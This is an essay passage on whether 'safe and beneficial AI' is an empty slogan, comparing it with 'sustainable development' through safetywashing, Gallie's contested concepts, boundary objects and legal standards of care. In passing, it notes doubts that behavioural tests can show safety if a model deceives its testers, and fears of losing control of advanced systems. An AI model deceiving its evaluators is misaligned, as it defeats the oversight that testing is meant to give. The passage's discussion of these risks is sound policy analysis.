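Khlaaf and Myers West make an argument of this kind about military AI. Its promoters want the United States to adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China, so they accept lower safety and security standards than military systems normally have to meet. Unreliable models then end up in defence systems and critical infrastructure, where adversaries can exploit their weaknesses, so the race may leave the country weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race, which suggests that competition does not force anyone to abandon strict limits. The precedent is imperfect, because Starr proposed his limit for power stations, while the race was to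 build bombs.

Developers reply that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do, so it is better if the people leading its development care about safety. Those people can then study the most capable systems and have some influence over other companies and governments. OpenAI argued in its Charter that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough on their own. The need to study these systems is hard to dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat understanding how AI systems behave as a prerequisite for preventing harm, and nobody can test a system that does not exist. But that is a reason to give safety researchers access to advanced systems, which they could have without working for the company that built them first.

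Some invented numbers show when the reply works. Suppose a careless developer, left alone, would build powerful AI with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and a careful one would build it with a 4 per cent chance. If the careful developer is sure to finish first, and the careless one then gives up, joining the race cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4. But suppose the competition makes both of them skip tests, so that the careful developer's risk rises to 8 per cent and the careless one's to 14. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 11 per cent, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

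Building it first is therefore no more a contradiction than economic growth with falling pollution. Whether it reduces the risk depends on how rivals react, which is hard to know in advance. But it is closer to incoherence than the Brundtland aim in one respect, because every country could in principle develop sustainably at the same time, while only one developer can be first. If five companies each try to be first because they trust themselves more than the others, four will fail, and all five will have made the race faster. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success would help if all five made it and agreed on who was careful.

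The two adjectives can also conflict. The invented release is beneficial on average but unsafe by the stricter limit, and a company that has promised both has not said which it would give up. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, noticed this conflict in a declaration that ministers from 29 countries made in New Delhi in December 2023. The declaration emphasized innovation more than the Bletchley declaration did, and he read its "balanced" language as implying that some compromises on safety might be necessary.

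### Companies and the good name of safety

Critics of technology companies use the term "ethics-washing" for the kind of appropriation that environmentalists complained about. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would require substantial concessions.

OpenAI, at least, has hardly used the language of ethics. Wilfley and colleagues found a form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of the 424 articles. Only seven of the 52 research articles that OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety" mentioned ethics in the text. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that companies tend to prefer procedural words such as "safety" and "responsibility" to more political ones about justice. That is plausible, but counting words cannot show whether a company kept its promises. A company may behave well without ever mentioning ethics,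 and may mention safety often because it has taken many precautions.

"Safetywashing" is a more specific accusation. Fearnley and Habli take the term from Ren and colleagues, who use it for presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety. For example, a company might test safety by asking its models hard questions about preventing chemical accidents. A cleverer model will answer more of them correctly, so the company can report that its new model is safer even if nobody did any safety work on it, and even though it may also be better at causing such accidents.

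Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineers and given them weaker meanings, so that AI systems appear to meet standards they don't meet. They call this "safety revisionism". A military buyer who knows what a safety case for a nuclear plant involves could wrongly assume that the AI company has done something similar.

Deepak P. worries more about harms that nobody sees. He describes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons connected with her gender. The system gives no explanation, so she cannot prove what happened, and the company can keep calling the system safe because nothing has visibly gone wrong. He fears that such systems will acquire a "veneer of safety". He also takes technology executives' enthusiasm for AI safety as a sign that it does not threaten their position. This is weak evidence, since executives might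 also support safety because they fear an accident.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a company can benefit from a term with two meanings. Polysemy, where a word has several related meanings, is usually innocent. It becomes strategic when speakers benefit from one meaning with one audience and can fall back on another when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues coin the word "glosslighting" for doing this with technical terms. One of their examples is "alignment", which suggests moral harmony between AI and human values but in practice often refers to how well a model scores on a narrow substitute for those values. They compare such terms to "clean coal".

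LaCroix and colleagues do not list "safe", but it fits the pattern they describe. When a company announces its safest model yet, the public understands that the model is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the model then gives a teenager dangerous advice, the company explains that "safest" referred to its score on a particular set of tests. Both statements may be true, and the company keeps the customers it gained from the announcement. LaCroix and colleagues do list "trustworthiness", which they translate as reliability on specific tests, and "trustworthy" is one of governments' three favourite adjectives.

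LaCroix and colleagues' accusation applies to speakers who could foresee the misunderstanding and kept using the word, even if they did not intend to deceive. This makes the accusation easier to prove but perhaps too easy to make, because almost any technical use of a familiar word will mislead somebody. A doctor who calls a dying patient "stable" may mislead the family without gaining anything from it. How a company responds to a challenge is probably a better guide. If it uses the narrow meaning to answer critics and returns to the broad one in its next advertisement, it benefits from the misunderstanding without having to defend the broad meaning.

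### Governments and the move from "safety" to "security"

Some governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. On 14 February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on national security and crime, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) recounts. Later that year, the United States replaced its own AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

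The summits' emphasis also shifted, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026). *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, said in Paris that he was there to discuss opportunity rather than safety. More than 80 countries signed the Delhi declaration, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported as stressing security and voluntary measures led by industry.

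The new word could make a practical difference. The British institute had earlier treated biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* thought a narrower approach might leave such concerns out, although some of the British work, such as preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, seemed to be continuing. One of them, Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, doubted the rebranding mattered much, because he thought everything governments had done before was "largely ineffective anyway".

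This is not a clear case of appropriation, because a government that wanted cover would keep the attractive word and ignore it. Dropping the word suggests that it had come to stand for commitments some officials did not want, which is mild evidence that it was not empty. But Sestito worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship, and a politician might drop the word for that reason alone. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* also holds that each change had its own cause, even though they all went in the same direction.

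"Security" is not much more precise either. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, and research on getting AI to write more secure computer code came fifth. They also call for consistent terminology. The change from "safety" to "security" could easily be lost in Chinese, because Chinese engineers have long translated both words as *anquan*.

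### The reversal test

In *Applause Lights*, Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the dangers of AI, describes hearing a conference speaker call for the democratic development of AI and asking what kind of democratic process he had in mind. The speaker suggested something like the Human Genome Project, but did not know how it would resolve conflicts between interest groups. Yudkowsky concluded that the word "democratic" worked like the sign that tells a studio audience to clap. He suggested detecting more blatant cases of empty language by reversing the sentence. "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" becomes "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI", which hardly anyone would say, so the original probably told the audience nothing new.

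"We want to build safe and beneficial AI" does badly on this test, since no company would announce a plan to build dangerous and useless AI. Yudkowsky ended with a parody of a speech made entirely of such sentences, including a hope to "ensure that the benefits of advanced technologies accrue to as many individuals as possible". OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, would fit easily into that speech. A promise to publish test results before every release does well, because a company worried about its trade secrets might openly refuse to make it.

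Yudkowsky accepted that people can have good reasons for saying something uninformative, such as introducing a topic, and thought what mattered was whether specifics followed. One reader who commented on *Applause Lights* objected that people do argue against balancing risks and opportunities, and gave radical pacifists as an example. Another thought that the audience learns from such sentences that the speaker is a moderate. The conference speaker complained that Yudkowsky had left out the part of his answer where he said that the problem was important and nobody had solved it yet.

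The result also depends on which opposite of the sentence one considers. Nobody wants dangerous and useless AI, but some people do want to give safety less weight relative to opportunity, and Vance came close to saying so in Paris. When politicians take that position openly, a company that publicly says it puts safety first is at least taking a side.

More importantly, the test measures how much a sentence tells people, not how much it commits the speaker to. A wedding vow to be faithful tells the guests nothing surprising, since nobody would vow the opposite, but the couple can hold each other to it because they have a fairly good idea of what would break it. "Safe and beneficial AI" is a weaker commitment, since two reasonable people could look at the invented release and disagree about whether the company had kept its word. Even so, an uninformative statement may matter because of who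 makes it. Seven years after the post, leaders of the field signed an open letter on AI. One reader noticed that it closely resembled the parody and yet marked a milestone for AI safety.

### Where the comparison fails

"Safe and beneficial AI" has most of the faults that critics found in "sustainable development", but the two cases differ in at least five ways, only some of which make the AI phrase look worse.

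Sustainable development was an aim for every country, whereas Gekker and colleagues note that AI development is concentrated in a small number of private labs. This should make "safe" easier to enforce. Regulators can watch a few companies more closely than every farm and factory, and if those companies agreed on what "safe" means, their definition would cover most advanced systems. But one company's loose interpretation can affect hundreds of millions of people at once.

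These companies also write the phrases themselves. The Brundtland commissioners wrote their definition for others to follow, so governments could interpret it loosely but not change it. A developer that finds its own wording inconvenient can change it, as OpenAI did with its mission statement. This mostly supports the critics, although a company that chose its own words will find it harder to complain that outsiders are holding it to an unfair standard.

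AI also changes faster than the environment does. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted papers on AI safety by subject. Research on understanding how models work fell from 56 per cent of the papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while research on making models robust, limiting what they can do and anticipating attacks rose from 18 per cent to 60. Some years had few papers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the change is large. A definition based on 2020's research could have missed much of what mattered five years later, which is a reason to leave the general phrase open. But fast change also helps a company that wants to quietly switch between meanings. LaCroix and colleagues think that new AI terms become established at a speed rarely seen in other sciences and are then hard to dislodge.

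Some harm from AI might be irreversible, as is some environmental damage, such as the extinction of a species. But much of the damage that worried the Brundtland commissioners builds up over decades, which gives people time to notice it and argue about what to do. Some AI researchers fear that humans could permanently lose control of advanced systems. If that is a real possibility, nobody can wait for the first disaster to find out what "safe" should have meant, and leaving the limit undecided is much more dangerous than it was for most environmental problems. If it is not, AI and environmental damage differ little in this respect.

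Environmentalists can count fish and weigh sulphur. They usually agree on what they are measuring, even when they argue about how much is too much. AI has few measures of this kind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt whether watching a model's behaviour could ever provide strong enough evidence that it is safe, particularly if the model might deceive its testers. This gives developers more freedom to choose tests that make their models look safe. Unlike a forest, however, the same model can be run thousands of times under controlled conditions, if the company gives testers access.

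## The case that open-ended terms are useful

Defenders of "sustainable development" mostly concede that people interpret it differently. Some think important political terms normally work this way, and that a phrase with a fixed meaning would have done less good. Their philosophical argument is that certain words stay open because people have good reasons to disagree about them. They also make practical arguments about how groups can get things done despite disagreeing. If they are right, a developer who promises "safe and beneficial AI" without defining it may be starting a useful argument.

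### Words that people have good reason to argue about

The philosophical argument comes from Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie noticed that people argue endlessly about whether something is art or whether a country is a democracy. Each side keeps insisting that its own use of the word is the right one, and offers evidence for it, even after realising that the other side uses the word for a different purpose. By contrast, two people who discover that they mean different things by "biweekly" stop arguing. Gallie thought that some of the disputes about art and democracy were genuine, even though no argument could settle them. Observers tend to conclude instead that the two sides are muddled or simply want different things.

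He explained this with an imaginary sport, a little like skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction or spin. The champions are the team that plays best, but there are no points, no end of season and no official judges. Each team has loyal supporters, and other people start supporting whichever team impresses them. Each group of supporters calls its own team the champions and knows that the others disagree. They disagree both about which team is best and about what makes a team the best.

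Gallie gave five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to praise some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. Changing circumstances must alter what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict. Finally, each user must know that others use the word differently and have some appreciation of their criteria.

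A muddled word could meet all five conditions. If the fast bowlers and the accurate bowlers were playing two different games, each game could have its own champions and there would be nothing to argue about. So Gallie added two more conditions. Everyone must accept the authority of an original example, such as a great team of the past whose play they all try to continue. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains that achievement or develops it as far as possible. The fast bowlers, for example, might never have become so fast without trying to win over the other team's supporters.

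Gallie notes in a footnote that a contested concept can also be ambiguous, because people start with different descriptions of the achievement in mind, and vague, because one proper use of the word does not reliably show how it will properly be used next. To show that arguments about "safe" or "sustainable" are empty, critics would therefore have to show more than ambiguity and vagueness. They would also have to show that the people arguing have no common example to continue, or gain nothing from the argument.

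Gallie thought people could rationally change their minds in disputes over open-ended terms. Suppose a half-hearted supporter of a bowling team known for accuracy watches a team known for speed play superbly on a difficult ground, and changes sides. Committed supporters of the accurate team don't switch, but they admit the performance counted for something and expect their own team to answer it. In the same way, a researcher who worries mainly about terrorists using AI might read a careful study of biased medical software and decide that "safe" has to cover bias too. Colleagues who disagree might still feel they had to answer the study's argument.

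He was cautious about the benefits. He thought the rivalry might do more harm than good, for instance if the supporters neglected their work or split into savage political factions. He asked whether competition between rival uses of "democracy" was developing the democratic tradition or just worsening conflicts between nations, and declined to predict the outcome. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would take their opponents more seriously, but admitted that some might give up on persuasion and try to get rid of their opponents instead.

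### What "sustainable development" has in common with "democracy"

Michael Jacobs compared sustainable development with democracy in his reply to Beckerman, part of the 1995 discussion by Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski. Beckerman had complained that nobody could work out from the Brundtland definition what to preserve. Jacobs answered that the most famous definition of democracy, "government of the people, by the people, for the people", is just as short and vague. Both definitions capture a core idea, and people then need more precise rules to apply it. He added that one could equally call Beckerman's own preferred aim, welfare, impractical, since Beckerman accepted that people could define it however they wished.

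Jacobs also thought the phrase "sustainable development" had already done some good. It had helped people get past an unhelpful quarrel about "zero growth", and it had drawn attention to future generations and to the link between environmental damage and poverty. But he claimed only that it had produced an unprecedented level of "at least rhetorical" political commitment, and he admitted that its "motherhood" character can breed cynicism. Beckerman's environmentalist opponents could have agreed, because many of them were complaining that the commitment was only rhetorical.

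Jacobs (1999) sets out the idea more fully in *Sustainable development as a contested concept*. He distinguishes a general level of meaning, on which people agree easily, from the rival conceptions beneath it. These conceptions differ on how much the subject covers, how much equality it requires, how far the public should take part and how strictly to protect the environment. On this view, a minister who thinks sustainable development allows a factory and a villager who thinks it requires keeping the forest are having an ordinary political dispute, and they would still have to decide what to do with the forest if they stopped using the phrase.

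In *Mapping Sustainable Development as a Contested Concept*, Connelly (2007) places rival conceptions of sustainable development on a triangle whose corners represent economic growth, environmental protection and social justice, each pursued regardless of the other two. Sustainable development is a blurred region around the middle, and the more weight a policy gives to one goal, the closer it lies to that corner. The usual scale from weak to strong sustainability runs from the growth corner to the opposite side, so it groups together everyone who wants to restrain growth. It doesn't distinguish a conservationist who would move villagers out of a wildlife reserve from a campaigner who would let them stay and farm.

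Connelly points out that writers on all sides reject the phrase "sustainable development", including neo-Marxists, free-market economists such as Beckerman and "deep Greens" who put nature before people. This is decent evidence that the phrase has some content, since they would have less reason to reject it if it were compatible with whatever anyone wanted. But people can also reject a phrase because they think it is empty or because they dislike its users.

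Connelly's practical example is a widely respected local programme in northern England, part of the Local Agenda 21 initiative that followed the Earth Summit. In public, the council and its partners presented a strong economy, lifelong learning, the environment and strong communities as equally important. When Connelly interviewed people there in 1999 and 2000, he found much less balance. One officer thought the programme was about the global environmental crisis and that its extension into social and economic issues "can't be allowed to happen". Another cared more about helping communities organise themselves than about the environmental results. A third described the effort it took to get disabled access and unemployment into the programme's list of indicators, over the objections of colleagues who said these were not sustainable development.

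All three people quoted believed passionately in sustainable development, and the phrase kept them in one programme. The argument about indicators had a result. If the council measures disabled access, somebody will notice when access gets worse. The quotations show people using an open-ended phrase to argue for something specific, and at least one of them getting it. But three quotations from one council cannot show how often this happens, or whether the council built anything different because of it.

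Connelly accepted that companies could exploit the same openness. He quoted a claim by Monsanto, the agricultural chemicals and seed company, that its activities and the use of its products "positively affect agricultural sustainability". He also saw a problem for people who agree with him that the concept is contested. They cannot honestly claim that theirs is the only possible reading, yet they have to campaign as if it were the right one. A democrat who opposes a one-party state that calls itself a democracy is in the same awkward position. Most democrats seem to manage by saying that they understand the rival use and that it is wrong. Monsanto's critics could say the same about its use of "sustainability", although this would not oblige Monsanto to do anything.

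### Signing first and defining later

Diplomats sometimes leave a term undefined on purpose so that parties who disagree can accept the same text, a practice called constructive ambiguity. Suppose two countries share a river. One believes that "sustainable use" forbids any new dam, and the other believes that it allows dams that leave enough water for the fish. They won't sign a treaty that defines the term, but they can sign one that leaves it open, set up a joint commission and start counting fish. When somebody proposes a dam, the two countries will have to argue about it, but by then they will know more about the river and will have only one dam to consider instead of all possible dams. After a few such decisions, "sustainable use" will have a meaning that neither country would have agreed to at the start.

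Robinson thought that any precise definition of sustainable development would exclude people whose views it didn't reflect. He thought it was better to let definitions, "perhaps many of them", emerge from attempts to put the idea into practice.

The obvious objection is that the constraint comes mostly from the commission rather than the term. Without the commission, the country that wants dams could build one after signing and call it sustainable. Robinson saw this too, and wrote that people need processes that let them express their differences "without creating paralysis". His own attempt at such a process, the Georgia Basin Futures Project in western Canada, worked with 17 public, private and non-profit organisations. Residents used simple computer models to explore possible futures for their region and see which trade-offs they could accept. After four years the researchers were still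 studying whether this was a good way to involve communities. Robinson also warned that conversation does not remove differences in power or access to resources.

A developer's founding document may also contain constructive ambiguity. Researchers who want to go slowly and investors who want products can both support "safe and beneficial AI", and the company might not exist if its founders had insisted on settling that disagreement first. But the people most exposed to a bad decision, such as workers whose jobs the system replaces, usually have no part in these negotiations. Each country in the river example accepts the undefined term because it expects to have a say when the first dam comes up, whereas the public has no comparable say in the developer's decisions.

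### Sharing a word without sharing a definition

Groups can also cooperate without settling on one meaning. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer studied how amateurs, professional scientists and administrators worked together at a zoology museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. They used the term "boundary object" for something that different groups can adapt to their own purposes but still recognise as the same thing. One of their four types is the standardised form, such as one that records where somebody caught an animal. A weekend collector and a professor can both use it, even if the collector cares about preserving wildlife and the professor about testing a theory.

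*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that "AI safety" works this way. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* connected safety with independent audits and with preventing harms such as discrimination. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, focused on models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. Yet people with either concern could contribute to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered civil rights and job losses as well as biological weapons and foreign actors training powerful models.

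The shared word also lets newcomers join the argument. Extreme risks dominated the discussion at the Bletchley summit. The day before she attended, US vice president Kamala Harris gave a speech in London in which she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked whether that was not existential for her. Wang takes this as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety. Because the summit was about "safety" rather than "preventing human extinction", the organisers would have had to explain why her example did not count, and could not simply have replied that she was changing the subject.

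But Wang doesn't think every use of the word opens up debate. He argues that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are mostly about competition, and that talk of an AI cold war presents them as a safety measure and hides the possibility that rivalry with China makes a catastrophe more likely. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "cold war" support ideas of safety that mainly serve particular commercial and political interests.

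Applying the idea to a slogan raises a further problem. Star and Griesemer identified two activities that made cooperation at the museum possible, developing boundary objects and standardising methods. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, later complained that much of the work using her concept had concentrated on the freedom to interpret the object and neglected the rest of the model, including the working arrangements around it. If every collector had filled in a different form, the professor could not have used the results. Developers who all say "safety" but run different tests and choose which results to publish are more like those hypothetical collectors than the museum's actual ones.

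### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for a compromise that leaves deeper disagreements unresolved. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose such agreements for AI policy, where people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, often seem at odds with people worried about far more powerful future systems. The method suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve. Stix and Maas say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

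An open-ended term lets people agree on actions without agreeing on the reasons for them. People who focus on AI's current harms and people who focus on a future catastrophe may never agree on how likely the catastrophe is, but both could want researchers to think harder before publishing work that others might misuse. The first camp is thinking of fraud and disinformation, the second of the eventual release of much more dangerous systems. Stix and Maas suggest that the camps could also work together on military AI, on disinformation and on protecting people from systems that manipulate what they see and believe. Neither camp has to give up its theory, and politicians hear one proposal instead of two. As a precedent, Stix and Maas describe the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals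 and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

This is a good argument for working with people whose reasons one rejects, but it gives little support to "safe and beneficial AI". The countries in the river treaty agree on a general term and leave the dams for later, whereas in Stix and Maas's version people agree on a specific policy and leave the general theory for later. Stix and Maas recognize this difference. They give a certification scheme with named safety tests as an example of a proper agreement, and the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" as an example of a sloppy one. They call an agreement that stops at such principles a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it discourages people from discussing their differences without producing a policy.

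Stix and Maas also acknowledge that the camps may not know where their agreement ends until a new question breaks it, and that a hurried agreement may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They accept that their proposal depends on AI policy being urgent and on the disagreements being hard to resolve, and that others could dispute both.

### The danger of defining too early

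A precise definition can also be wrong. Suppose a government had banned unsafe models in 2023 and defined them as those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the level at which Biden's order generally required developers to report. Suppose also that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability each year. After three years, a developer could build a model as capable as the banned ones with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The new model would be legal, but unsafe by the government's original reasoning. If the law had simply banned "unsafe" models without defining them, a regulator could have applied it to the new model without waiting for the legislature.

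Some rules stay useful longer than others. Stix and Maas think that people with different expectations about AI should look for policies that neither assume further progress nor become obsolete if it happens. They mention a California law requiring AI systems to identify themselves, which seems to make sense however capable the systems become. But it is hard to think of a test for dangerous abilities that would last as long, because the abilities keep changing.

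This is a strong argument against a permanent definition, but a much weaker one against having any definition. A developer could keep the general aim while publishing the tests it is using this year, the results that would stop a release, and a date for revising the tests. Outsiders would then have something to check in the meantime. Open-ended terms let developers lower their targets as well as raise them. Gallie's teams may strengthen their claim through a "bold raising or sagacious lowering" of their targets as conditions change, but they still have to persuade the supporters. A developer that lowers its targets because a rival is about to release a better model may call this sagacious, and outsiders who never knew the old targets have no basis for disagreeing.

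Some environmental lawyers defend "sustainable development" against the charge of vagueness in a related way. They see it as a way of making decisions, whose main rule is to consider the environment together with development instead of afterwards. Other rules are that polluters should pay and that the public should take part. They say the term cannot cover just anything, because no reasonable person would call it sustainable to clear a rainforest and impoverish the people who live there. Specialists then fill in the details for particular fields, such as forestry or building. They did something similar for "wetland", which started as a polite word for a swamp and is now the subject of a sophisticated US protection programme.

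The rainforest example shows that the phrase has a limit, but most disputes concern projects well within it. When ministers propose destroying a forest, the plan is usually meant to make most people richer. An official can also consider the environment conscientiously and still approve the project, as the same lawyers acknowledge. Their defence is strongest where decades of treaties, court cases and professional practice have given the phrase some content. "Safe and beneficial AI" is much younger, and much of the practice that could give it content takes place inside companies.

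### Who can contest the phrase inside a company

Each of these arguments assumes that several parties use the term and that none of them controls it. The river example involves two countries, and the museum example involves collectors and professors. But when a developer promises safe AI, whoever decides on the release may be the only one whose interpretation counts. Gallie's conditions help show how much this matters.

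| Gallie's condition | "Sustainable development" among governments and campaigners | "Safe AI" inside one company |
|---|---|---|
| The word praises an achievement | Yes | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: growth, environment, justice | Yes: accidents, misuse, bias |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| Circumstances change what counts | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Users know and understand rival uses | Usually | Only if staff can disagree openly |
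| All accept an original example | Partly: the Brundtland report | Doubtful |
| Competition improves the achievement | Uncertain | Uncertain, and rivalry may cut testing |

The top four rows depend mostly on the word, and the other three depend on the people using it. "Safe AI" passes the top four easily, as expected given that the meaning of "safety" has widened.

Employees may well understand each other's criteria. Suppose a company's safety team wants three more months of testing and its product team thinks the model is ready. Both appeal to the company's promise of safe AI, and both may have good arguments. So far they resemble the supporters in Gallie's game. But that game has no official judges, whereas the chief executive can end this argument by releasing the model. Nor is the chief executive neutral, since the company's investors want it released and the chief executive answers to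 them.

It is also hard to say what original example they would all be trying to continue. Nobody has yet built an advanced AI system that everyone accepts as a model of safety. Safety engineers' practices might serve as the example, but Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use the engineers' terms more loosely than the engineers do. A company's charter might also serve, but the company can rewrite it.

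Customers who care about safety could move to a more careful developer, as Gallie's floating supporters move between teams, and this would push all developers to improve. But supporters in his game can watch every match, while most customers see only the finished product and the company's description of its tests. They may be more impressed by what the product can do, and if they are, competition will improve the product and shorten the testing.

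A defender could reply that the argument over "safe" extends beyond any one company. Researchers, journalists, governments and rival companies all take part, and they can embarrass a company whose reading is too convenient. Employees can resign and explain why. Across the field, "safe AI" probably does meet most of Gallie's conditions, and one company's ignoring the argument doesn't make the whole of it a sham. But debate at conferences and in newspapers may have no effect on the person who approves a release. The council officer who wanted disabled access among the indicators had to win over colleagues, and the council then measured something it would otherwise have left out. The equivalent in an AI company would be a chief executive having to postpone a release because somebody else's reading of "safe" prevailed.

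## The case that the rules around a phrase decide whether it binds

Courts often hold people to a reading of their duties that they don't share. Motorists must take reasonable care, but no rule lists everything this involves. A motorist who hits a cyclist may sincerely believe that 40 miles an hour was reasonable on a wet road, but if a court disagrees, the motorist or an insurer pays. "Reasonable" is at least as vague as "safe", and most motorists still slow down in the rain. This suggests that a vague promise can bind as long as someone other than the person who made it decides what it means.

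US courts usually look to an industry's standards and practices when they decide how much care a company owed, but they can also decide that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radio receivers and their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but the judges thought they should have. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on AI developers' legal duties, applies this reasoning to AI. Many leading developers did not appear to have the plan that US government guidance recommends for halting work on an unacceptably risky system. The tugboat case suggests that a court could fault them however common the omission was.

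*Operational Agency* (2026) extends the same case to developers' own records and argues that a company with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. A developer that released a model after its own tests showed serious dangers would be like a tug owner who had a radio but ignored the forecast. Courts may not accept these analogies, because a missing radio is easy to recognise, whereas experts could disagree about whether a week of tests was too little.

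### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "reasonable care" a standard and a numerical speed limit a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. The paper treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. "No driving above 55 miles an hour" is a simple rule, but lawmakers could also write forty pages of speed limits for different roads, vehicles and kinds of weather. A judge applying a standard could likewise consider one fact or many.

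Like a legal standard, "safe and beneficial AI" leaves its specific requirements to be decided later. Legislators who write a standard into law can usually rely on courts or an agency to decide them. But if a company adopts a general phrase and nobody outside the company has that job, the requirements may never be decided, or the company alone may decide them.

The same adjectives could therefore have different effects in different documents. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how governments should regulate "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Its example of a principle is that such systems should be "safe and secure", and its example of a rule is that developers must check models for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. It recommends that policymakers start mainly with principles, have regulators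 and third parties closely oversee compliance, and probably move towards rules over time. A company could copy the principle word for word into its mission statement without adopting the oversight.

### The clear core and the doubtful margin

Lawmakers cannot write rules that need no interpretation. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the undisputed cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Nothing about a toy car settles whether it counts as a vehicle under the rule, he argued, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding.

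In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle every case in advance. They do not know what situations will arise, and they have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has chosen peace and quiet over the convenience of motorists. But until a child turns up with an electric toy car, nobody has considered how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. Both problems seem worse in AI, where developers are often surprised by what their models can do.

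Hart described two ways for a legal system to handle vague standards. Legislators can require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and let an agency specify what that means for the industry after an inquiry that hears both sides. They can also let people strike a reasonable balance for themselves, "subject to correction by a court", as they do with reasonable care. The court asks whether a precaution would have averted substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping to look and listen before a crossing sacrifices almost nothing, unless the driver's passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Similarly, delaying a chatbot that writes advertisements for six more months of testing might be a small sacrifice, but the same delay might be a large one for a system that finds treatments for dying patients.

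Courts also make a standard more definite as they use it. Hart thought that if judges treat earlier decisions as precedents, their rulings work much like an agency's detailed rules. After twenty cases about wet roads, a motorist's lawyer can predict the twenty-first fairly well. A company could do something similar by publishing its reasons for each release and following them the next time, but it could also abandon those reasons when they became inconvenient.

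In some industries, he preferred to have an agency specify the standard before anyone faced punishment. He thought it unfair to make an enterprise interpret vague words for itself when it might learn only afterwards that it had broken the law. Vagueness instead benefits an AI company that decides what "safe" means in its own mission statement, if no agency or court can rule its interpretation wrong.

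### How organizations come to define compliance

Even an outside interpreter may not constrain a company, because the interpreter may adopt the company's own reading. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how this happens in a 1992 study of employers and the US Civil Rights Act, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024) summarises. The Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it. Edelman argued that organizations work out what a law means when it is ambiguous, regulates their procedures and is weakly enforced. Employers responded to the Act by creating new offices and grievance procedures. Other employers were likely to copy any structure that survived legal challenges.

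Lawyers and judges then began to treat the structures as evidence of compliance. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what it requires. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. Judges were most likely to do so when the employees bringing the case lacked clout, and when the legal question concerned something judges could not observe, such as an employer's motives.

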